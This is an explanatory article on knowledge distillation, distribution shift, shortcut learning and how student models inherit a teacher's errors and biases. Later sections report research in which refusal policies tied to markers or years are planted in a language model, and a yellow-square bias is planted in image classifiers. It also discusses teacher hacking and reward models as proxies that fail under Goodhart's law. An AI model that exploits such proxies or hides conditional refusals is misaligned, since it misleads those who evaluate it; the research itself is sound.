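# Why a teacher model's knowledge can mislead its student on new data: distribution shift, Goodhart effects and how to discount a source model

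## What does it mean for one model to learn from another?

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. It is the best-known of several methods for building a new model from what an existing one has learned, instead of relying only on raw data and human labels. Developers usually use distillation because a very large model, or an ensemble of models whose predictions are averaged, can be accurate but too slow or expensive to serve to many users. A small model trained on its outputs often keeps most of the accuracy.

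Rich Caruana and his collaborators had already compressed ensembles into single models before *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its name and its usual form. In one of the paper's experiments, a single speech-recognition network classified 58.9% of short audio frames correctly, and averaging the predictions of ten such networks raised this to 61.1%. A single network of the same size, trained partly on those averaged predictions, reached 60.8%.

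The teacher is itself a trained model, and it makes most of its mistakes on data unlike its training data. How those mistakes affect the student depends on the method used to transfer the knowledge.

### Outputs, weights and scores

The most direct way for a student model to learn from a teacher is to train on the teacher's outputs. A developer gives the teacher a set of inputs, records its outputs, and trains the student on them. The developer may record only final answers, such as a class name or a paragraph of text. Practitioners call these answers pseudo-labels when the teacher labels data that no human has labelled and the student trains on those labels as if they were true. The developer may instead record the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible answer, which carry far more information but require access to the teacher's internals. Someone who can use the teacher only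 through a chat service usually gets text.

Knowledge can also pass through a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In fine-tuning, a developer copies a pretrained model's weights and continues training on new data, so the new model starts with everything the old one learned. Hinton and colleagues also did this with a collection of 100 million images in 15,000 classes. They trained one generalist network, then started each of several specialists from the generalist's weights and trained it further on classes that are easy to confuse, such as types of mushroom.

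In the remaining route, the student produces an answer and another model scores it. The standard grader is a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers people would prefer. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces this method to the InstructGPT recipe of 2022, in which OpenAI fine-tuned a language model on human demonstrations, trained a reward model, and then used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to raise the scores the reward model gave the language model's answers. A general-purpose language model can also do the grading. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, cites Zephyr, a small model whose developers had stronger models rank candidate answers and then trained it on the rankings.

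Many students learn from other models in more than one way. DeepSeek made its R1-Distill models by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on text generated by its own model, R1, so each student got its starting weights from one model and its training text from another.

### Soft labels, temperature and the loss

A classifier's last layer produces one number per class, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. A human label is "hard", meaning that it names a single class. The teacher's full list of probabilities is a soft label. Hinton and colleagues explained the value of soft labels with a picture of a BMW. A good classifier gives "garbage truck" only a tiny probability, but that probability is still many times larger than the one for "carrot", and the ratio contains information about which classes resemble each other.

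When a teacher is very confident, these small probabilities barely affect training. Hinton and colleagues therefore divided the logits by a temperature T before applying softmax:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit for class i, qᵢ is the resulting probability, and the sum runs over all classes. For logits of 10, 5 and 0, the probabilities at T = 1 are about 0.993, 0.007 and 0.00005. At T = 5 they are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The order is the same, but the smaller probabilities are large enough for the student to learn from. Both models use the raised temperature during training, and the student returns to T = 1 afterwards.

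Learning from a larger model can greatly improve a smaller one. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. Training the smaller network to also match the large network's soft labels at a temperature of 20 reduced its errors to 74.

Training adjusts the student so as to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong it is. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *ShiftKD*, a benchmark of distillation methods, give the standard loss as a weighted sum, which for one input is

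L = α · KL(p ‖ q) + (1 − α) · CE(y, q)

In this formula, p is the teacher's probability distribution over the possible answers, q is the student's, and y is the true label. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. CE is the cross-entropy, here −log q(y), which is small when the student gives the true answer a high probability. The weight α lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the teacher counts relative to the labels. Training minimises the average of L over the training inputs. When the temperature T is raised, engineers multiply the teacher's term by T², because its effect on the student's weights otherwise shrinks by that factor.

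Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results when they weighted the true labels considerably less than the teacher's outputs. They still found the labels useful, because a student too small to match the teacher exactly does better if it errs towards the correct answer. Where the inputs have no labels, the teacher's weight α has to be 1, so the loss measures only how closely the student matches the teacher.

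"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" also points to a weakness in soft labels. At high temperatures, distillation comes close to matching the student's logits to the teacher's one by one, including those for classes the teacher considers very unlikely. The teacher's training hardly constrains those logits, so they may be mostly noise. For a very small student, with 30 units in each layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked better than higher or lower ones, which suggests that ignoring some of the teacher's outputs can help.

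### Forward and reverse KL

The KL divergence between the teacher's distribution p and the student's distribution q is KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) · log(p(a) / q(a)), summed over all possible answers a. It is not symmetric. The loss above uses the forward KL, which puts the teacher's distribution first and heavily penalises the student for giving almost no probability to an answer to which the teacher gives high probability. Swapping the two distributions gives the reverse KL, KL(q ‖ p), which penalises the student for giving probability to answers to which the teacher gives low probability.

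The difference matters when the student cannot match the teacher exactly. Suppose the teacher splits most of its probability between two good words, A and B, and gives almost none to a third, C. One imperfect student spreads its probability evenly across all three words, and another puts nearly all of it on A.

| | A | B | C | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | | |
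| Even student | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Narrow student | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward KL favours the even student, which covers both good words but often produces the bad one. Reverse KL favours the narrow student, which rarely produces the bad word but also almost never produces one of the good ones. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) makes the same point with a teacher whose distribution has two peaks and a student that can have only one. Forward KL spreads the student's peak across both of the teacher's peaks and the gap between them, while reverse KL places it on one of them.

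### Offline and on-policy data

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, predicting each token from the prefix, which is the prompt plus any text that already follows it. The distillation loss therefore applies at every position in a text, and whoever trains the student must choose where the texts come from.

In offline distillation, the simplest arrangement, the teacher generates a set of answers once and the student trains on that fixed set. In on-policy distillation, the student generates an answer, the teacher computes its own probabilities for each next token along that answer, and the update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student then generates new answers and the cycle repeats. On-policy distillation is attractive because a deployed student has to continue from its own text, including its mistakes, and a stored set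 of teacher answers contains few examples of how to do that.

Song and Zheng distinguish two properties that people often confuse. Data is "on-policy" when the current student generates the prefixes, and "offline" when the collection stays fixed. Text that an earlier version of the student generated was on-policy when the developers collected it, but it becomes stale as training goes on. Fresh answers drawn from the teacher for every batch are neither offline nor on-policy.

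The distinction between learning from a teacher's outputs and learning from its scores is less clear in on-policy distillation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese language model, describes comparing the teacher's and student's probabilities over the whole vocabulary at each position. *Motif 3* (2026) uses only one number per token as a score, the log probability that the teacher gave to the token the student chose. This takes less computation, but *DeepSeek-V4* says that estimates of this kind are noisy and often make training unstable.

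### Distillation in 2026

Distillation is now routine in building language models. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes three uses. The oldest, using a large model to train a small one, is still common. *The Future of Facts* (2026) lists Google's Gemma 3 as trained with an undisclosed external teacher during pretraining, and the smaller Qwen 3 models as distilled from larger ones in the same family.

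A newer use of distillation is to merge specialist models. Developers found that skills gained in one round of reinforcement learning tend to fade in the next, so they train a separate expert for each field, such as mathematics or code, and then distil all of them into one student using text the student generates. DeepSeek-V4 and NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) each had more than ten such teachers. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve, and Motif 3 had seven. These teachers are usually the same size as the student and better only in their own field, so it is important to send each prompt to the right one. In both Solar Open 2 and Motif 3, the student was trained only to match the teacher at this stage. The Motif developers switched off the automatic checks of whether an answer was right.

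In the third use, the same model is both teacher and student. Cursor, which makes coding tools, adds a hint to the prompt of its Composer 2.5 model, then trains the model to behave the same way without the hint.

Laboratories that favour distillation over reinforcement learning argue mainly that a teacher grades every token, while a reward is typically one number for a whole attempt. Hugging Face cites the Qwen3 report, in which distillation gave better results than reinforcement learning with about a tenth of the computing time. Lambert and Timbers describe merging by on-policy distillation as "surging", but the practice is not universal. They found no mention of it in the recipe for Kimi K2.5, and Microsoft did not use it for MAI-Thinking-1. Microsoft did use offline distillation, combining its specialist models by fine-tuning on their written reasoning.

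Companies also train on their competitors' models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, which describe increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). Wright (2026) reports in *What Is AI Model Distillation?* that OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of the practice, and Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba. A developer that trains on a competitor's model has little control over the teacher and does not know exactly what its training data contained.

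### Home distribution, transfer set and target distribution

Three datasets matter in any of these arrangements, and they may differ. For example, a hospital might train a large model to find tumours in its own scans, which its radiologists have labelled. A second hospital, with different scanners and older patients, wants a small model that runs on its own computers, and decides to train it to copy the first hospital's model.

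The first hospital's scans are the teacher's home distribution, the kind of data it was trained on and is known to be accurate on. The transfer set is the scans on which the student learns to copy the teacher, which might come from the first hospital, a public archive or the second hospital's unlabelled files. The target distribution is the scans of the second hospital's future patients. The standard loss relies on training and test data coming from the same distribution, as Zhang and colleagues note, and a student trained with it may fail when they do not. A distribution shift is any such difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is later used on.

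A gap between the transfer set and the target can be harmless. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the transfer set of their digit experiment and then tested the student on all ten digits. It made 206 errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes. Most of the errors on threes occurred because the student's bias for "3", a single number that affects how readily it gives that answer, was too low. After the researchers raised it, the student classified 98.6% of the threes correctly, although it had never trained on one. It had learned enough about what a 3 looks like from the teacher's soft labels for other digits. It helped that the teacher had trained on threes, so they belonged to its home distribution, and that the researchers chose the correction by looking at test results, which requires labelled data from the target.

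The second hospital has neither advantage. Suppose the teacher reads 95% of the first hospital's scans correctly but only 80% of the second's. A student that agrees with the teacher on every scan at the second hospital is also right on 80% of them. A student that agrees on 98% is right on between 78% and 82%, because the two models' accuracies can differ by at most the share of scans on which they disagree. Without labels for these scans, the second hospital's engineers can measure how often the student agrees with the teacher, but not how often either is right.

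The difficulty remains whichever transfer set the engineers choose. If they use the first hospital's scans, the teacher's answers are good, but the student is not trained on the kind of images it will have to read. If they use their own scans, the student is trained on the right kind of images, but a fifth of the teacher's answers are wrong.

In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) write ρ for the true distribution of good answers and stress that the teacher's distribution only approximates it. If the loss measures only distance from the teacher, on texts that cover everything the teacher might produce, it reaches zero only when the student matches the teacher, errors included, rather than ρ. Closeness to the teacher is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal, and proxies tend to stop tracking the goal once someone optimises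 them (Goodhart's law). Reward models have the same defect because they only approximate what people prefer.

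## Why do learned models fail on data unlike their training data?

The teacher in the hospital example misread 5% of the scans from its own hospital and 20% of those from the second. The model was the same in both places, so the extra errors came from a difference between the scans. Statisticians describe such differences with the joint distribution P(x, y), the probability of meeting an input x together with its correct label y. It factors in two ways:

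P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

P(x) describes which inputs occur and how often, and P(y | x) is the rule that links an input to its label. P(y) is how common each label is, and P(x | y) describes what inputs with a given label look like.

### Kinds of shift

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, defines the common kinds of shift according to which of these factors changes.

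| Shift | Changes | Stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x) | P(y \| x) | A hospital starts to treat older patients, but the same scan still means the same diagnosis |
| Label shift | P(y) | P(x \| y) | An epidemic makes pneumonia more common without changing how it looks on an X-ray |
| Concept shift | P(y \| x) | Nothing in particular | A new email user wants the newsletters that other users marked as spam |

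Label shift changes the correct prediction for individual inputs too. Suppose a shadow appears on the X-rays of 80% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of patients without it. If 10% of all patients have pneumonia, a patient with the shadow has it with probability 0.31. If half of all patients have pneumonia, the probability is 0.80. A teacher trained before the epidemic would keep giving patients with the shadow soft labels near 0.31, even though it had learned correctly what pneumonia looks like.

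Another classification looks at the features that do not determine the label, such as the background of a photograph. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, call it diversity shift when some of these features occur in only one of the two datasets. They call it correlation shift when the features occur in both but go with different labels. With p for the training distribution, q for the test distribution and z for a feature of this sort, the two measures are

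diversity shift = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

correlation shift = ½ ∫_T √(p(z) · q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y | z) − q(y | z)| dz

S contains the values of z that occur in only one dataset, and T contains those that occur in both. Each measure lies between 0 and 1. Training on photographs and testing on cartoons gives a diversity shift of 1 if style is the only feature that matters. The standard example of correlation shift is a set of handwritten digits that researchers coloured red or green. Suppose two labels are equally common, and the colour matches the label in 90% of training examples but only 10% of test examples. Both colours appear in both datasets, so the diversity shift is 0, but the correlation shift is 0.8.

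*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift, and attributes correlation shift to a hidden variable that affects both the feature and the label. Ye and colleagues tested 15 training methods designed for unfamiliar data, and most of them beat ordinary training on one kind of shift or neither. They also measured some correlation shift between ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and ImageNet-V2, a later collection that looks almost the same to people. Zhang and colleagues use the same two categories to test distillation methods.

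### Extrapolation

On inputs unlike its training examples, a model's answers depend on its form and on how its developers trained it. Zhao gives a short proof that no learning method can guarantee accuracy on such inputs. He considers a set A of inputs that occur in the target distribution but never in the training distribution, and two worlds where the correct labels are opposite on A and the same everywhere else. The training data are identical in both worlds, so a given method produces the same model in both. In at least one, that model is wrong on at least half of A.

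A model can still do well on new inputs if it makes the right assumption about how they relate to the training inputs. A straight line, for example, assumes that a trend continues at the same slope. Suppose the truth is y = x² and the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The straight line with the smallest mean squared error is y = x − 1/6. Its mean squared error is 1/180, or about 0.0056, and it is never off by more than 1/6 in that range.

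Between 2 and 3 the same line is far too low. At x = 2 it gives 1.83 instead of 4, and at x = 3 it gives 2.83 instead of 9. On this interval its mean error is 4.0 and its mean squared error is about 17.3, roughly 3,000 times its mean squared error between 0 and 1. This is pure covariate shift, because the rule y = x² has not changed. Another straight line, 5x − 37/6, fits the new interval well, with a mean squared error of 1/180, but the data between 0 and 1 gave no reason to choose it.

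### Shortcuts

A model can also fail because it relies on a cue that predicts the label only in the training distribution. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data from that distribution but fails on other data. As a demonstration, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network could have separated them by shape, by position or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and it used position. When the researchers moved the objects, its accuracy fell to chance.

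Geirhos and colleagues also describe a real classifier that detected pneumonia well on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token visible in the image. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the classifier could guess the diagnosis reasonably well from the hospital alone.

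A shortcut is sometimes the best available predictor on the training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The doctors may have used information that was not in the photograph, in which case the most accurate model on that dataset would have to use the ink. But a model meant to help with diagnosis would be used on lesions that nobody had marked yet, so it could not rely on the ink.

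If a model relies entirely on a shortcut that agrees with the correct label 95% of the time in the training data but 10% of the time in new data, its accuracy falls from 95% to 10%. Zhao points out that if the shortcut is equally reliable in all the training data, nothing in those data shows that it is unstable. Data from several sources help only if the shortcut's reliability varies between them.

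The usual test of a model cannot expose a shortcut, because developers typically set aside a random fifth of their data for testing, and the shortcut is as common in that fifth as in the rest. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) makes this point about fake-news and sarcasm detectors that relied on text length. It recommends also testing on a dataset from another source and checking accuracy with length held constant.

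Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) report in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* that large language models use shortcuts too. To correct for this, they have another model rewrite each input so that the shortcut changes, then take a weighted average of the predictions. But the right weights depend on the training distribution, and the trained model and unlabelled test data are not enough to determine them without further assumptions.

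### Underspecification

Many different models often fit the training data equally well, and something arbitrary determines which one the developers get. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. They illustrate it with a standard epidemic model that has two unknowns: the transmission rate β and the number of days D for which a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, and only this difference can be estimated from the case counts. The rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 1.2 and D = 1 and when β = 0.25 and D = 20. Both versions fit the early data, but at the peak about 1.5% of the population is infected in the first version and about 48% in the second.

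Neural networks have the same problem on a much larger scale. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier already trained on a much larger set of images. They tested the copies on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on heavily pixelated versions of them, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

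| | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
| Accuracy on pixelated images | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| Disagreement between two copies on ImageNet (classes shared with ObjectNet) | 24.5% | 9.4% |
| Disagreement between two copies on ObjectNet | 50.9% | 25.3% |

The figures after ± are standard deviations across copies. On ImageNet the copies were almost equally accurate, but on pixelated images the spread in accuracy among the ResNet-50 copies was more than 20 times as large. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on altered ones. More data and a larger model reduced the spread but didn't eliminate it.

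The same researchers found a similar pattern in genetics. They built 1,000 models that predicted the pressure inside the eye about equally well for British participants in a medical database. A model's performance on that group was only weakly related to its performance on non-British participants, with a rank correlation of 0.135. A developer who uses one such model as a teacher has in effect picked it at random from many. Another model that did just as well on the original group would have given the student different labels on unfamiliar data.

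### Training that selects the wrong behaviour

A model may be able to answer correctly on new data but fail to do so because training has favoured a different behaviour. To show how this can happen, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, fine-tuned a small language model on multiple-choice questions, each preceded by "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". The training data contained equal numbers of examples of two behaviours, or policies. Under the policy named Alice, the model answers A-marked questions correctly and refuses B-marked ones. Under Bob, it does the reverse. Each response begins with the policy's name, so the researchers could see which one the model was following. After fine-tuning, it followed each about half the time.

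Next they used reinforcement learning on A-marked questions only, rewarding each correct answer. Accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on A-marked questions but fell from 0.40 to zero on B-marked questions, although the questions were the same. The model had switched almost entirely to the Alice policy.

Let wᵢ be the share of responses that follow policy i, and let rᵢ be that policy's average reward on the training tasks. The model's expected reward is J = Σ wᵢrᵢ. If the shares come from a softmax over adjustable numbers ηᵢ, the derivative of J with respect to ηᵢ is wᵢ(rᵢ − J). Training therefore raises ηᵢ for policies that earn more than the average and lowers it for the others, regardless of what they do on tasks outside the training set. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that in this idealised setting the share of every policy with less than the highest reward shrinks to zero.

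In another version, the markers were years from 2024 to 2027, and each policy refused questions marked later than a certain year. Training on questions marked 2025 and then on questions marked 2026 raised accuracy for each year in turn, but accuracy on 2027 stayed at zero. Regular retraining on recent data would not have prepared this model for the next year's questions.

The researchers planted these behaviours, so the experiments show that such a failure is possible, but not how often it occurs naturally. The main result also held for three other starting models, one of them with 27 billion parameters, and in a version that replaced the artificial markers with two different question sets.

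### Confident errors

These failures do more damage because a model's confidence often doesn't fall along with its accuracy. Softmax only compares the classes a model has, so a tumour classifier given a photograph of a dog still divides all its probability between "tumour" and "no tumour". As Zhao notes, one logit may be much larger than the others on such an input, which makes the model very confident.

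A model can even become more confident as inputs move further from its training data. For example, a two-class model with logits x and −x, trained on inputs between −1 and 1, gives the first class a probability of 0.88 at x = 1. At x = 5, far outside that range, the probability is 0.99995, whatever the correct label is. Distillation uses these probabilities as soft labels, so a teacher may give its most confident labels on inputs unlike any in its training data.

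A model that is well calibrated on data like its training data, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy, may not be well calibrated on new data. D'Amour and colleagues compared two classifiers of retinal photographs that differed only in their random seed. The classifiers' calibration was nearly identical on the four camera types in the training data but clearly different on a fifth.

### A bound on the error in a new domain

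Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on the error of a model in a new setting. It applies to classification with two classes:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here h is the model, and ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are its error rates on the source and target distributions. The divergence d(S, T) measures how much the source and target inputs differ relative to a given class of models, such as all networks of a certain size. Any two models in the class disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs, and the divergence is twice the largest gap between these fractions across all pairs of models. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single model in the class can achieve.

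The proof uses the fact that if two models give an input different labels, any third label must differ from at least one of them. Let h* be the model that achieves λ.

1. On the target, the error of h is at most the error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree.
2. That disagreement rate is at most ½ d(S, T) higher on the target than on the source.
3. On the source, h and h* disagree at most as often as the sum of their error rates there.

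The bound on a model's target error is the sum of its source error, half the divergence and λ. If these are 5%, 10% and 4%, the target error is at most 19%, though it may be much lower. When the source and target inputs are very different, the bound can exceed 100%, which makes it useless.

Engineers can measure the source error with labelled source data. They can estimate the divergence without labels by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The better the classifier does, the larger the divergence. They cannot estimate λ without target labels, because it includes an error rate on the target.

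Suppose the source and target inputs are identical but every label is reversed. The divergence is zero, and no amount of unlabelled data would reveal a difference. But any model that is right on an input in the source is wrong on it in the target, so a model with 5% error on the source has 95% error on the target. Every model's two error rates add up to 1, so λ = 1. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020) similarly warn in *A Survey on Negative Transfer* that maximum mean discrepancy, a popular measure of the distance between two sets of inputs, may fail when the labelling rules also differ.

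Making the inputs look more alike is not always safe either. Some methods reduce the divergence by training a network to remove any information about which domain an input came from. Zhao points out that this can increase λ if the labels depend on the information removed.

### Why a perfect copy has the teacher's error

The same reasoning explains the limit that the second hospital's engineers faced. If a student mislabels an input, either the teacher mislabels it too or the two models disagree on it. The student's error rate is therefore at most the teacher's error rate plus the rate of disagreement. Exchanging the two models gives the same inequality in the other direction, so

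|ε(student) − ε(teacher)| ≤ disagreement between student and teacher

This holds for any number of classes and any distribution, as long as all three quantities are computed on the same distribution. When the disagreement is zero, the two error rates are equal.

If the transfer set differs from the target distribution, the student may disagree with the teacher more often on the target than it did in training. For two-class models, the divergence limits the increase:

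target error of student ≤ target error of teacher + disagreement on transfer set + ½ d(transfer set, target)

Better distillation reduces the disagreement, and a better choice of transfer set reduces the divergence. Neither affects the teacher's own error on the target.

Suppose the teacher is the straight line from earlier, x − 1/6, which is the best line between 0 and 1, and a developer needs a model for inputs between 2 and 3. The developer has the teacher label many inputs from that interval and trains a second straight line on them. All the labels lie on the teacher's line, so the student reproduces it and the distillation loss is zero. The student's mean squared error against the truth is about 17.3, the same as the teacher's, and more labels from the teacher would not change it. With just two correct labels, at x = 2 and x = 3, the developer could fit the line 5x − 6, whose mean squared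 error on the interval is 1/30, about 520 times smaller.

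## When does a student inherit its teacher's errors and biases?

A student that copies its teacher perfectly has the teacher's error rate. Most students copy imperfectly, and many also train on true labels, which pull them away from the teacher's mistakes. How much a student inherits depends first on how much weight the labels get.

### When the labels and the teacher disagree

Suppose 90% of the inputs of a certain kind belong to class A and the rest to class B, but the teacher gives A a probability of 0.2. A developer trains a student on both the labels and the teacher's probabilities, using the standard loss with a teacher weight α of 0.7.

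Over many such inputs, the average loss equals a constant plus the cross-entropy between the student's distribution q and a blend of the teacher's distribution p and the true one, ρ. It is lowest when q equals the blend, so the student's best probability for A is

q = α · p + (1 − α) · ρ = 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41

The student therefore answers B and is wrong on 90% of these inputs. Without the teacher it would have answered A and been wrong on 10%. Its answer switches where q = 0.5, which happens at a weight of

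α = (ρ − 0.5) / (ρ − p) = 0.4 / 0.7 ≈ 0.57

Below that weight, the student still answers A, but with less confidence than it should. A teacher that gave A a probability of 0.45 would change the student's answer only at weights above 0.89, while one that gave it 0.01 would do so at any weight above 0.45. Confident mistakes are therefore the most dangerous, and teachers often make them on unfamiliar inputs.

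The calculation assumes that the student can freely set its probability for these inputs and that the developer has labels for them. Without labels, α is 1 and the student gives A the teacher's probability of 0.2.

### Errors outside the transfer set

Developers often distil a teacher on the examples it was trained on. A large network gets nearly all of those right, so its outputs on them contain few mistakes for the student to copy. The student can still acquire the teacher's mistakes on other inputs if it learns to generalise in the same way.

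*What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (Ojha, Li et al., 2022) uses a linear classifier to explain how a student can inherit its teacher's errors. The classifier computes a score w · x + b from m input features. Hard labels show only which side of the boundary each training point is on, and many boundaries fit them. The teacher's scores also show how far each point is from the boundary. If the student matches the scores of m + 1 points in general position, its w and b must equal the teacher's. The student then agrees with the teacher on every input, even those far from the training data.

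A distilled neural network matches its teacher only partly. Ojha and colleagues distilled VGG19, an image classifier, into the smaller ResNet-18 using ordinary ImageNet photographs, then counted how often the two chose the same class, right or wrong. A ResNet-18 trained on labels alone agreed with VGG19 on 75.6% of ordinary photographs, and the distilled one agreed on 77.2%. Distillation raised agreement from 33.6% to 37.6% on sketches and from 12.8% to about 31% on silhouettes. The student and teacher still agreed much less on these unfamiliar images than on photographs, but distillation increased their agreement more.

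The researchers also altered images very slightly so that a ResNet-50 teacher misclassified them. These images fooled an independently trained ResNet-18 44% of the time and a distilled one 52% of the time. When the teacher was a vision transformer, which has a very different design, distillation made no difference (about 22% in both cases). A student seems to copy its teacher's mistakes more readily when the two networks have similar designs. It can even acquire a trait from training data unrelated to that trait.

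In another experiment, a biased teacher made a fair student unfair. Both models classified the gender of faces from seven racial groups. The teacher trained on 4,000 images from each of six groups and none from the seventh. The student had 3,850 images, 2,000 of them from the group the teacher had never seen. When trained on labels alone, the student was about equally accurate for all groups. The teacher was more accurate overall but relatively poor on the group missing from its training data.

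After distillation, the student's overall accuracy rose, but less on that group's faces than on the others. This uneven improvement made the student unfair, even though more than half of its images had correct labels.

### Rare classes and small groups

In other experiments the disadvantaged group did lose accuracy. In *Teacher's pet*, Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) distilled a 34-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet into a student of the same design. The distilled student's average accuracy over the 1,000 classes was 0.42 percentage points higher than that of a student trained on labels alone, but its accuracy was 2.60 points lower when each model was scored on its own ten worst classes. Distillation lowered accuracy on the worst classes in all six combinations of teacher and student size they tried, by 0.43 to 3.80 points.

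The same pattern appeared outside image recognition, in an experiment where random forests (collections of decision trees) predicted whether people in a set of census records earned more than $50,000. Distillation raised overall accuracy by 3.10 points but lowered it by 5.94 points for Asian men and 2.38 points for Black women.

A class's rarity partly explains whether distillation hurts the student's accuracy on it. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 equally common classes, distillation improved accuracy even on the worst class. The researchers then removed images until the most common class had 100 times as many examples as the rarest. Distillation still raised average accuracy, by 2.17 points, but lowered accuracy on the worst class by 1.46 points. A rare class can still be easy to learn, however, and when they did the same to a ten-class dataset, accuracy on the worst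 class rose by 4.40 points.

The teacher's confidence seems to matter more. Lukasik and colleagues sorted the classes of the unbalanced CIFAR-100 into ten groups by the teacher's accuracy. In five groups, the teacher on average gave some wrong class a higher probability than the right one. The student was generally less accurate than the teacher in those groups, so it had amplified the teacher's errors. The two networks had the same design, so the student's size can't be the reason.

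As a remedy, the researchers gave each class its own teacher weight:

α_y = max(0, average of [p_y − mean probability of the other classes])

Here p_y is the probability the teacher assigns to the correct class y, and the average runs over labelled examples of that class that the teacher did not train on. If there are L classes and the average of p_y is m, the expression in brackets averages (L · m − 1) / (L − 1). With 100 classes, a teacher that assigns the correct class 0.60 on average gets a weight of about 0.60. A teacher that assigns it 0.05 gets a weight of about 0.04, so the student learns that class almost entirely from the labels.

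| Accuracy (%) | Labels only | Plain distillation | Weight set per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced CIFAR-100, all classes | 43.2 | 45.4 | 48.6 |
| Unbalanced CIFAR-100, ten worst | 2.3 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| ImageNet, all classes | 76.4 | 76.4 | 76.6 |
| ImageNet, ten worst | 23.6 | 22.0 | 23.2 |
| Unbalanced ImageNet, 100 worst | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The remedy more than repaired the damage on the unbalanced CIFAR-100 and repaired most of it on ImageNet, but it did nothing for the worst classes of the unbalanced ImageNet. It matters which classes get which weights, since shuffling the weights among the classes of the ordinary CIFAR-100 lowered accuracy on the ten worst classes from 56.6% to 53.1%.

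Lukasik and colleagues set the weights using examples from the training data. The weights therefore reflect which classes the teacher is weak on in the training distribution, and they may be wrong for a target distribution where it is weak on other classes. Weighting by class is one of several ways to limit the influence of a teacher that may be unreliable.

### Biases inherited through weights

A developer who fine-tunes a biased model might expect clean new data to overwrite the bias in its weights. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, show why this can fail, again with a linear classifier. For one training example, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights w is

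(σ(w · x) − y) · x

where σ turns a score into a probability and y is 0 or 1. Each update is therefore a multiple of the input x. Suppose one entry of x records whether a yellow square appears in the image, and the old model gives that entry a large weight. If none of the new images contains the square, the entry is always zero and its weight never changes. The new data are clean, but they provide no reason to unlearn the bias.

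To test whether neural networks inherit a teacher's bias, Salman and colleagues planted one. They added a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, trained a ResNet-18 on the altered dataset, and fine-tuned it on other datasets without squares. Adding a square to an image then turned a right answer into a wrong one more often than it did in models that had started from clean ImageNet data, even if only a small fraction of the original images had contained the square. The effect was stronger when the researchers retrained only the last layer than when they retrained the whole network. With most other network designs, retraining every layer left much less of the bias.

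Next they put the square on random images of every class in the new data, so that it no longer predicted the class. This removed the bias when they retrained all the layers, but only part of it when they retrained just the last one.

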